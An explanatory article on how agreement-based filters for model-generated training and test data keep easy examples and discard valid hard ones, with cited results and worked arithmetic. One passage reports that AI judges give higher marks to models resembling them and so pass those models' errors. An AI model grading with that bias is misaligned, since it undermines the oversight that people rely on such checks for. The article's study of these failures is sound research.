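# How self-consistency filters bias synthetic training and evaluation data toward easy cases

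## What is a self-consistency filter, and why is it used?

Developers train and test language models on examples, such as questions with answers, programming problems with solutions, and pairs of responses in which one is better. Models now write many of these examples, wholly or partly. Such examples are called synthetic data, and much of their appeal is their low cost. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, built a test set of 1,000 pairs of conversations between users and software agents for $23.63, a little over two cents a pair.

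Some of the problems that models generate are flawed. A model may write a question with no answer, or with three, or leave out a fact that the solver needs. It may also write a good question and attach the wrong answer. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for generating practice problems, notes that even the strongest models produce questions that nobody could answer as written. Human readers could catch many of these errors, but there are too many problems to check by hand. For *rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset of competition-style programming problems, Microsoft researchers had a model write 1,565,632 candidates, and even a good programmer needs some time to decide whether one is solvable.

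So developers also use a model to check the examples. A self-consistency filter keeps an example only if model outputs agree, either with each other or with the example's existing label. Papers use "self-consistency", "cycle consistency" and "round-trip consistency" for overlapping families of such rules, so "agreement filter" is a convenient name for all of them. These filters rely on an assumption about errors that *CodeT* (2022), a method for choosing among several model-written programs, states explicitly: wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so two of them will seldom agree by chance. The assumption fails for a consistent error, which is a wrong answer that one or more models give repeatedly.

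### The round trip

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, wanted more training data for a task in which a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. Passages were plentiful; questions about them were not. The team, at Google, trained three models on existing human-labelled data and ran them in sequence. Their own illustration is a passage about baseball:

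1. The passage reports that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903, against Pittsburgh. One model picks out a phrase that could serve as an answer: "1903".
2. Another model receives the passage and "1903" and writes a question to fit: when did the Red Sox first go to the World Series?
3. The last model receives the passage and the question, but not the answer. It returns "1903".
4. The two answers match, so the passage, question and answer go into the dataset together. Had the last model picked any other phrase, all three would have gone in the bin.

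This is called a round-trip filter, or cycle-consistency filter. Alberti and colleagues applied it to eight million stretches of text twice, using two sets of models. With models trained on SQuAD2, a collection of questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia passages, the filter kept 2.4 million examples (30%). With models trained on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, it kept 3.2 million (40%). The team then added some deliberately unanswerable questions and trained BERT, Google's language model of the time, on the result before training it on the usual human-written data.

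Adding the filtered synthetic data raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on the SQuAD2 test set from 80.0% to 82.0%. A larger run, with 50 million filtered examples and several models combined, reached 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for people. On the short answers of Natural Questions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 52.1 to 53.9. The gain came entirely from recall, which rose from 44.0 to 47.7, while precision fell slightly. Most of these figures measure the combined effect of the synthetic data and the filter, but the team also trained models without the round-trip check, and those did worse.

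They then checked by hand 46 examples that the filter had kept and 44 that it had discarded. Of the kept examples, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the discarded ones. So the filter does separate good examples from bad, but well over half of those it kept were still wrong. It also discarded more examples than it kept, so if these rates held for the whole corpus, it discarded between two-fifths and a half of all the correct examples. The samples are too small to be strong evidence, but they give no reason to assume that the loss was trivial.

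Later versions use one model instead of three. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 one or two examples from a small specialist dataset and had it write new passages, questions and answers in the same style. GPT-4 then answered each question again without seeing its first answer, and the team dropped the pair if the two answers differed, assuming the question was flawed. The filter didn't always help. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, the best model was trained with filtered data and scored 31.9% exact matches, against 30.8% for the same data unfiltered. When GPT-4 was shown two examples instead of one, the filter made the results slightly worse. On PolicyQA, a larger set about policy documents, the best model was trained with unfiltered data (32.2%, against 30.8% with the filter), which Samuel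 and colleagues attributed to the greater variety of the unfiltered examples. A third dataset had only nine test questions, too few to support a conclusion.

Round-trip checks are still used. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had small open models write solutions to questions without known answers, check those solutions themselves, and train on the ones that passed. Each solution had to pass repeated checks for cycle consistency, factuality and correctness, with every vote in favour. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.0 points on one mathematics competition and 6.7 on another. The benefit of filtering was clearest in coding, where training on unfiltered solutions left the model worse than before and training on filtered ones improved it. They also found that with few candidate solutions per question, a stricter check could leave too little to train on.

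### Other ways to agree

Search engines need a different round trip because a query leads to a document, not a phrase. In *PROMPTAGATOR*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model write queries for each document in a collection. They trained a first search model on all the resulting pairs, then ran every query through it and kept the pair only if the source document ranked first. Surprisingly, the filter improved results on 8 of 11 datasets even though the search model had learned from the same noisy pairs it was filtering. Across all 11, the average gain was 2.5 points on a standard measure of ranking quality. The filter made results worse on some datasets, including the two with the fewest generated queries.

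A majority-vote filter has the model answer the same question several times and keeps the example if enough of the answers match. Yu and colleagues applied one with a threshold of one half to 5,000 generated reasoning problems, which left 4,034. They also tried a stricter rule of their own, Answer-Consistency, which kept a problem only if the most common answer matched the one the model had worked out while inventing the problem. That left 2,926. A small model's average score on three mathematics tests and one science test was 53.0% after training on all 5,000 problems, 55.1% after the majority vote and 57.2% after the stricter rule. Results like these, in which less data gives a better model, explain much of the appeal of these filters. Yu and colleagues describe the problems that fail as "either incorrectly labeled or too difficult", and the filter discards both kinds.

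A model that checks its own output may accept its own mistakes, so Kulshreshtha, Belfer and colleagues (2021), in *Back-Training excels Self-Training at Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, separate self consistency, where the same model generates and criticises, from cross consistency, where different models do. The filter of Alberti and colleagues falls between the two, because it uses separate models trained on much the same data. In *WildSci*, a recent example of agreement across models, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions from scientific papers and collected eight answers to each, four from each of two models. Both models could also label a question unanswerable, and the team dropped it if most responses did so. They grouped the remaining questions by how closely the votes matched the generated answer. Where most votes went against that answer, Liu and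 colleagues say that the question may be hard or the answer may be wrong. Their main training runs used only the groups in which the majority matched.

Programs can also be checked by running them. *CodeT* samples both programs and tests from a language model, runs the programs on the tests, and groups the programs that pass the same tests. It uses the groups to choose an answer, but dataset builders have used the same idea as a filter. *rStar-Coder* had a model write several solutions to each synthetic problem, then ran them all on machine-generated inputs. It kept a problem if most solutions gave the same outputs on every input, and used those outputs as the test answers. This left 380,560 of the 1.57 million candidates (24%), and the team reports that the outputs are 96.8% accurate. *X-Coder* (2026) took the vote across solutions from several models to reduce the influence of any one model's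 quirks.

However, passing a weak test is little evidence that a program is correct. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), programming experts reviewed model-written tests and judged 21% of them correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but left out some cases, so a program with a bug in one of those cases would still pass.

### When the answer is already known

In rejection sampling, a model produces several responses to a query, and the developer keeps those that pass a check, typically a match with an answer already on file. A majority vote also selects among several responses, but it takes its answer from the responses themselves. *rStar-Coder* uses both procedures. The synthetic problems had no known solutions, so the researchers relied on agreement. For 37,754 problems written by human experts, they had reference solutions, so they ran those to get the true outputs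 and kept only the model solutions that reproduced them. STaR, a 2022 method that Lee and Liang contrast with their own, likewise keeps only the chains of reasoning that end in the correct answer.

Suppose the answer to a problem is 15 and a model answers 12 every time. A majority-vote filter accepts 12 with the highest possible confidence. A filter that checks against the known answer rejects all of those responses. It can still accept a bad argument that happens to end at 15, but it does not accept a consistent error in the final answer. Like the agreement filters, though, it can remove a well-posed problem from the training data, because it keeps nothing when no response is correct.

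The two procedures can produce quite different datasets from the same questions. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge (a model that scores or compares the outputs of models) for answers about images, selecting its training pairs either by majority vote or by known answers. Majority voting led to scores 8.6% and 9.5% higher on two benchmarks, although the majority can be wrong where the model struggles. Voting also let more examples through, and cutting the majority-vote set to the size of the other one lowered the judge's performance, so quantity accounts for at least part of the gain. Evidence about rejection sampling therefore can't be used as evidence about agreement filters, or the reverse, and later sections need to keep the two kinds of result separate.

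### Two mistakes

An example is valid if it is well posed and has the correct label, whether or not any model can solve it. An agreement filter can make two kinds of error: keeping an invalid example (a false acceptance) or discarding a valid one (a false rejection). Consistent errors cause false acceptances. False rejections happen when the checking model gets a valid example wrong or gives scattered answers to it, so they are most likely for hard examples, meaning valid ones that that model seldom answers correctly. The rejected pool is everything the filter discards, both valid and invalid.

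Developers usually measure only false acceptances. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product descriptions for online shops, an expert reviewed 400 cases in which the generated label agreed with a vote among models, overturned 12 of them (3.0%) and was unsure about 6. This is a good reason to trust the agreed labels, but the audit did not cover the disagreements. Dai and colleagues did read some of the pairs their filter had removed. Most were rightly removed, because the query was too general or mentioned things that the document did not contain. They also noticed good pairs that had been removed because the search model ranked another document higher, but did not count them.

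Developers have understandable reasons to check kept examples more than rejected ones. They train on or publish the kept examples, so an error there is embarrassing in a way that a missing example isn't. Rejected examples also take more work to check because the models' answers conflict with each other or with the label. A person has to solve each problem from scratch, and some will be difficult. And once filtered data has outperformed unfiltered data, as it did for Yu and colleagues, the filter seems justified, though the comparison doesn't show how a model would do with the valid discards put back. A few projects do keep the disputed cases. *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (2026) describes a framework that treats agreement as a sign of confidence rather than proof, and keeps the disagreements for analysis.

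Chang and colleagues had people check both the pairs their filter kept and the pairs it discarded, which is less common. The conversations in each pair came from agents instructed to behave better or worse on some criterion, such as friendliness, and the label recorded which agent had the better instructions. Two judges then checked each pair in turn, and the filter discarded it if either judge preferred the conversation labelled worse. Human annotators agreed with the label for 84.6% of the pairs the filter kept, up from 73.3% before filtering. They also agreed with it for 14 of the 36 pairs the first judge rejected and 8 of the 10 the second rejected. By that count, the filter discarded 22 of the 110 correctly labelled pairs, or a fifth. The annotators' average confidence, which Chang and colleagues use as a rough gauge of difficulty, was only 0.02 higher for the filtered set than for the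 full sample on a scale from 0 to 2, so in this case the filter seems to have discarded valid pairs without making the set noticeably easier.

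## Why does agreement select for easy cases?

Chang and colleagues' filter discarded a fifth of the correctly labelled pairs, yet the pairs it kept were about as difficult as the full sample. That is possible because a filter changes the make-up of a dataset only if it accepts some kinds of example more often than others. Let *P(x)* be the share of generated examples that are of kind *x*, *a(x)* the acceptance rate for that kind, and *A* the acceptance rate for the whole pool. The share of kind *x* among the kept examples is then

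*Q(x) = P(x) × a(x) / A*

A filter that keeps 95% of the easy examples and 30% of the hard ones cuts the ratio of hard to easy examples by more than two-thirds. Keeping 10% of each kind would discard far more data but leave the ratio unchanged.

Agreement filters accept hard examples less often than easy ones, almost by definition. When the label in a round trip is correct and the model answers once, the example survives only if the model's answer is also correct. Its acceptance rate therefore equals its pass rate, and a hard example is one with a low pass rate.

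The generated pool may lean towards easy examples before any filtering, so an easy dataset doesn't prove that the filter is biased. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new versions were often valid, but they were easier for language models than the human-written originals. The procedure included some model-based filtering, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the writing and how much from the filtering.

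Rejection sampling favours easy problems too, by slightly different arithmetic. If a model produces *k* independent responses to a problem with pass rate *p*, the expected number of correct ones is *kp*, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For ten responses per problem:

| Pass rate | Expected correct responses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.99% |
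| 0.1 | 1 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |

The easiest of these problems contributes 90 times as many responses as the hardest, which will probably drop out of the dataset altogether. Sampling more responses makes the hardest problem more likely to appear at least once (the chance is 95% with 300 responses per problem), but it doesn't change the 90-to-1 ratio.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found both effects in part of MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of model-written solutions. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems that people had graded from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 was the largest group in the original training set but supplied only 10.5% of the kept responses, and 51.1% of its problems had no correct response. A model can solve many such problems if it gets enough attempts. One 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics solved 90%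 of a sample of MATH test problems at least once in over 100 tries at each. The bias was weaker on grade-school problems, as the formula predicts when nearly all the pass rates are high.

### A pool of 1,000 questions

Suppose a model generates 1,000 questions with answers, and an agreement filter checks them. The acceptance rates here are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any other rates.

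| | Generated | Acceptance rate | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and easy | 500 | 0.95 | 475 | 25 |
| Valid and hard | 300 | 0.30 | 90 | 210 |
| Invalid | 200 | 0.10 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.585 | 585 | 415 |

This filter raises the share of valid questions from 80% of the pool to 96.6% of the kept set (565 of 585), which is very good by the usual measure. But it also lowers the share of hard questions among the valid ones from 37.5% (300 of 800) to 15.9% (90 of 565), and 57% of the questions it rejects (235 of 415) are valid.

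A developer who read a sample of the kept questions would find few errors and have no reason to suspect a bias toward easy ones. This would be true even if the filter were far more biased. If the acceptance rate for hard questions were 0.05 instead of 0.30, they would make up only 3% of the valid questions kept, but the share of kept questions that are valid would fall only slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%.

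Suppose the developer uses the questions as a test. A model that answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones scores 74.4% on all the valid questions, but 86.2% on the valid questions that passed the filter. A better model, which answers 97% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, scores 86.9% on all the valid questions and 92.7% on those that passed. The filter raises both scores and cuts the gap between the models from 12.5 points to 6.5.

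These figures assume that the 90 hard questions that survived the filter are as hard as the 210 it discarded. The surviving questions are probably easier, because pass rates also vary within the hard group, and questions with higher rates are more likely to survive. If the tested models struggle with the same questions as the checking model did, the true distortion is larger.

### More votes and more rounds

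On a yes-or-no question that the model usually gets wrong, taking more votes makes a correct majority less likely. With 15 independent votes, the probability of a correct majority is 0.79 if the pass rate is 0.6 and 0.21 if it is 0.4. With 101 votes, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. The easier question is therefore 1.5 times as likely as the harder one to be answered correctly with a single answer, nearly 4 times as likely with 15 votes, and more than 40 times as likely with 101.

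This is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. People usually cite it to show that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. But the majority is almost certain to be wrong if each voter is right less than half the time.

With more than two possible answers, the result depends on how the model's errors are spread. Suppose the model answers correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many different numbers, giving none of them more than 10% of the time. With enough votes, the correct answer will almost certainly be the most common, so a rule that accepts the most common answer will keep the question. A rule that requires half of the votes, like the majority vote that Yu and colleagues tried, will almost certainly discard it. But if 55% of the answers are the same wrong number, both rules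 will tend to accept that number unless there is a separate label to compare it with.

Stricter tests for programs can have a similar effect. In one experiment in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, researchers kept a program only if it passed all of its model-written tests, and varied the number of tests from one to four. A language model then rated the difficulty of the remaining problems. Requiring more tests removed hard problems disproportionately. One likely reason is that some tests contain mistakes, and a correct program fails a mistaken test. If each test has a 95% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, a correct program passes four tests 81% of the time. If that chance falls to 70% for a harder problem, a correct program passes all four only 24% of the time. Some hard problems were presumably removed because their programs were wrong, and a model's rating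 is a rougher measure of difficulty than a pass rate, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The bias also compounds when the output of one round of filtering becomes the input to the next. The pool of 1,000 has 60 hard questions for every 100 easy ones. If the acceptance rates stay at 0.95 for easy questions and 0.30 for hard ones, each round multiplies that ratio by 0.32, leaving 19 hard questions per 100 easy ones after one round, 6 after two and 2 after three.

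Fixed rates are a strong assumption. If a developer runs the same filter twice over one pool, the hard questions that survived the first pass are more likely than average to survive the second, so the ratio falls more slowly. A model that trains on the kept examples may also improve, which would raise the acceptance rate for hard questions. However, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that solutions to hard problems became scarcer over repeated rounds of self-training.

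### Invalid or hard?

This bias would matter little if a developer could pick the valid hard questions out of the rejected pool, but disagreement alone does little to identify them. The filter in the example rejects 90% of invalid questions and 70% of valid hard ones, so an invalid question is only about 1.3 times as likely to be rejected as a valid hard one.

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested where the round trip fails. They gave 16 language models an answer, asked for a question to fit it, and then had each model answer its own question. In one case, GPT-4 had to write a question whose answer is 488, and it asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. It then correctly answered its own question with 77, so the round trip failed because the question was wrong for its label, 488.

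A mismatch can arise in three ways:

- The question doesn't fit the original answer, but the model answers it correctly, as in the case of 488.
- The question is valid, but the model gets it wrong.
- The question doesn't fit, and the model also gets it wrong.

A filter that only compares the two answers cannot distinguish these cases. Balepur and colleagues could separate them because they also used GPT-4o to judge whether each question fitted its answer. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 90% of the time.

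The usual cause depended on the subject. When the answer was a number, the models often wrote bad questions. Claude Opus, for example, answered its own invalid questions correctly in 33% of cases. When the answer was an obscure fact, the errors usually came from answering the question. So the same round-trip filter might remove mostly faulty questions from a set of arithmetic problems and mostly valid, hard ones from a set of specialist trivia.

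Other work gives more reason to doubt that a model's failure to answer its own question is evidence of a bad question. Gill and colleagues cite the generative AI paradox, West and colleagues' finding that language models can create content they struggle to reason about. Such a model would write good questions and then fail its own check. Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern is not universal. Models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons with textual answers, but they were much worse at writing questions when the answers were numerical, in some cases by more than 80 percentage points.

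The results also partly support filtering. When the models wrote questions for a plain number, the invalid questions tended to be more difficult and often involved several steps, while the valid ones were more often a single calculation or a simple fact. If attempts at hard questions go wrong more often, some of the hard material that filters appear to lose is faulty, and a developer who restored everything the filters rejected would also restore many errors.

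### Errors that repeat

Sometimes a model gives the same wrong answer to a hard question repeatedly, rather than scattered answers. If a vote among those answers supplies the label, the label will be wrong, and rechecking it with the same model will confirm the error.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are. They sampled 15 answers to each question in addition to the model's default answer, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So a larger share of their errors are ones that agreement can't catch.

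Tan and colleagues then tested several methods of detecting errors. One measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. When the errors were inconsistent, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the sampled answers don't differ when an error is self-consistent. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more telling because it suggests that these errors look more like correct answers even inside the model.

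*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, 2026) reports a larger experiment on much harder questions. In it, 53 people on a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of trials, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same overall accuracy, reached that level of agreement in 62% of trials, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

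That 48% figure should be treated with some caution. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of questions, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A few GPQA questions may also have incorrect reference answers, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. But a small check on newer models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of 48 questions, and was wrong on 36% of those questions. Agreement correlated with correctness in every condition of the main experiment, but the correlation never exceeded 0.59, so agreement doesn't reliably show that a label is correct on questions this hard.

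### When the checkers share mistakes

The obvious remedy is to bring in a second model. How much this helps depends on how far the two models' errors overlap, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact expression for it. Suppose that two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *e₁* and *e₂*, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. They both accept the same false claim at the rate

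*e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))*

The first term is the rate expected from independent checkers, and the second is the increase from shared mistakes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the second checker made mistakes only where the first did too, the figure would be 5%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, five times the independent rate.

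Several large comparisons have found that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, so that two accurate models wouldn't seem similar just for being right. The pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some overlap above the random rate is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a filter based on agreement can still let those shared mistakes through. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different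 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Across 130 models, similarity to other developers' models rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. They also had nine models judge written answers without a reference solution, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the team controlled for accuracy. A checker with this bias will tend to pass the errors of any generator that resembles it.

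A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes a panel is worth, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

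All nine agreed on 319 of the items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Two-thirds of the items had moderate or high disagreement among people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But a panel judging which of two responses was better, a task with clearer answers, was also worth only 2.0 votes.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one would hope. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. With one method of reading the judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted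 a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because about half of the shared errors came from the formula's first term, which depends on how accurate the models are and not on how different they are. These comparisons used classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, whereas a data filter normally uses written answers, so the exact figures may not carry over.

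A second model can catch many of the first one's consistent errors, even if it often makes the same error when it does fail. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, and they detected more errors when they added signals from a second model. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, which started with questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started with questions that one model got wrong, many of which the other may have answered correctly or inconsistently.

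The form of the question matters too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that at least one model in a pool almost always answered a multiple-choice question correctly, including on GPQA. When the models answered the same GPQA questions without options, there were some that every model got wrong, as there were among open-ended problems in mathematics and coding. With four options, at least one model is likely to pick the right one, if only by luck. If every available model gets an open-ended question wrong, no combination of their votes can produce the right label.

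Even a fully independent second checker would not remove the preference for easy questions. If both checkers have to accept a question, their acceptance rates multiply. In the pool of 1,000, a second checker with the same rates as the first would lower acceptance from 0.95 to 0.90 for easy questions, from 0.30 to 0.09 for hard ones and from 0.10 to 0.01 for invalid ones. The kept set would be 99.6% valid, but only 5.6% of its valid questions would be hard.

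## How many valid hard examples do these filters throw away?

The acceptance rates in the pool of 1,000 were made up. Measuring real ones requires knowing which discarded examples were valid and how hard they were. Papers on synthetic data rarely report either, and more often give the yield, the share of generated examples that passes the filter.

A low yield doesn't by itself mean that a filter is losing good data. In *KARL* (2026), a project that trains search agents on synthetic questions, one round began with 13,882 question-answer pairs and ended with 1,218, or 8.8%. But about 40% of the pairs were removed as duplicates. An agent then tried each remaining question eight times, and the developers removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Any valid questions too hard for the agent would be in the always-wrong group, along with questions whose reference answers were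 wrong. After manual inspection, the developers thought the filtering seemed justified, but they ran no experiment to measure its effect.

### Reading questions

Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, applied the round-trip filter of Alberti and colleagues to two sets of generated questions about Wikipedia passages. In the first set, a model had also chosen the answers. The filter discarded 59% of these questions, leaving 93,866 of 229,297. A model trained on the remaining questions gave exactly the reference answer to 86.3% of held-out questions, compared with 79.1% without filtering. In the second set, the answers were phrases that people had chosen for SQuAD1.1, an earlier version of SQuAD2. The filter discarded 43% of these questions, leaving 24,310 of 42,472, and raised the score by only 0.6 points.

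This suggests that most of the filter's 7.2-point gain came from removing bad answers. When the answers were already good, there were fewer errors to remove, and the harm from losing data was easier to see. BERT-Large, an older model that needs more training data, scored 79.0% after training on all the questions with human-chosen answers and 76.5% after training on only those that passed the filter. Some of the 18,162 discarded questions surely didn't fit their answers, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

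Puri and colleagues addressed this by generating two questions for each answer and filtering them separately. This raised the score from 86.3% to 87.1% with model-chosen answers and from 84.0% to 85.6% with human-chosen ones. It also roughly doubled the amount of training data, which may explain part of the gain. However, the method doesn't recover the hard questions that the filter rejects. If the first question is valid but too hard for the filter and the second is easy, the dataset keeps the answer with only the easy question.

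Puri and colleagues also filtered the same pool of about 85,000 questions with human-chosen answers using three different models. The models kept 34,341, 45,888 and 47,772 questions, so for at least 13,000 questions, whether they were kept depended on which model did the checking. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger model answers more questions correctly and therefore keeps more valid ones. The largest model did keep the most, but size can't be the only factor, because the two smaller models were about the same size and one kept a third more than the other.

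In *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2020) worried that round-trip filtering would drop good questions that were too difficult for the filter model. They replaced it with a likelihood score, the probability that the generating model gave to its own answer. They generated ten question-answer pairs for each passage and kept the five with the highest scores. Because they ranked pairs only against others from the same passage, they kept as many from a hard passage as from an easy one.

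With synthetic data alone, the likelihood score beat the round trip on biomedical abstracts (by 1.7 points) and film plots (0.4), but did worse on Google search questions (0.5) and news articles (1.1). The results are close, and the likelihood score takes less compute because it needs no second model. However, it may favour easy questions too. When Shakeri and colleagues sorted pairs by likelihood, they found a strong correlation between higher scores and better round-trip results. They compared models trained on the surviving pairs, so their results don't show how many difficult, valid questions either filter removed.

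### Questions meant to be difficult

Losing valid hard examples matters most to developers who want hard questions. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) trained a question generator partly on questions that people had written to fool reading models. A filter that keeps only what a reading model can answer works against that aim. To reduce this conflict, they used six models that differed only in their training seeds, and compared several ways to clean up 566,730 generated pairs.

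One method was a strict round trip, which kept a pair only if all six models returned the original answer. Another was relabelling, which left a pair unchanged if at least five of the six returned the original answer. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed on an answer, that answer became the new label. Relabelling discarded only questions on which no two models agreed.

The table shows how often a model trained on each version of the data gave exactly the reference answer. Each of the last three columns covers questions that people wrote to fool a different model, from BiDAF, the weakest, to RoBERTa, the strongest.

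| Method | Pairs kept | Ordinary questions | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 566,730 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 25.2 |
| Confidence in the choice of answer | 362,281 | 68.4 | 42.9 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| Probability of the question | 566,725 | 69.3 | 43.5 | 36.3 | 26.2 |
| Estimated effect on validation errors | 288,636 | 68.1 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| Round trip, all six agree | 250,188 | 74.2 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 31.9 |
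| Relabelling | 528,694 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| Relabelling and answer confidence | 380,785 | 75.1 | 56.5 | 47.9 | 36.0 |

Agreement beat every other signal by a wide margin, even on the hard questions, so the round-trip check was useful. Relabelling did about as well as the round-trip check on ordinary questions and 3.3 points better on the hardest. That lead shrank to 1.3 points when Bartolo and colleagues cut every version to 15,000 question-answer pairs, so part of it came from the amount of data.

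These figures also give a rough estimate of the loss. The researchers read 30 questions from the generator they went on to use and judged 28 of them valid. If the same share, 93%, of all the pairs were valid, the strict round trip discarded at least 53% of the valid ones, even if everything it kept was valid. The sample is tiny, and its questions were probably written for answers people had chosen, whereas a model chose the answers in the full pool. But if only 80% of the pairs were valid, the loss would still be at least 45%.

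Relabelling has its own risk, because it treats an answer shared by two near-identical models as correct. Both models probably made the same mistake on some of the restored questions, and that mistake became the label. The better test scores suggest that restoring the questions did more good than harm overall, but they don't show that the new labels were right.

### Mathematics problems with known answers

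Most of these doubts about validity don't apply to Tong and colleagues' audit of MetaMathQA, because people had written and solved the problems. The filter was rejection sampling on responses from GPT-3.5, and 51.1% of the hardest problems ended up with no correct response. Faulty problems almost certainly don't explain that result.

The filter may not have misjudged a single response. Each response it discarded ended in a wrong answer and did not belong in the training data. Yet more than half of the hardest problems disappeared, a loss that is visible only when one counts problems instead of responses. An audit that checked a sample of rejected responses by hand would find none that were wrongly rejected.

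A model can solve most of these problems with enough attempts. Difficulty-aware sampling relies on this by giving harder problems more attempts. The 51.1% therefore reflects GPT-3.5's ability and the number of responses that MetaMathQA's developers sampled. They would have lost fewer problems with a stronger model or more responses.

### Programs and their tests

For code, the evidence on difficulty and validity comes from separate experiments in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. In the difficulty experiment, requiring more model-written tests removed hard problems disproportionately. Each version of the training data contained 70,000 synthetic examples, so only the mixture changed. Models trained on the data improved by 3 points when the requirement rose from one test to two, then got worse as it rose further.

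The difficulty ratings are a weak point because Command A, the Cohere language model that gave them, received the solution as well as the problem. A long or intricate program may have led it to rate a simple problem as hard.

To assess validity, the human review used 300 Python programs, 200 that had passed their model-written tests and 100 that had failed. Junior programming experts judged the tests and wrote more, which two senior experts then corrected and extended. Of the programs that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests.

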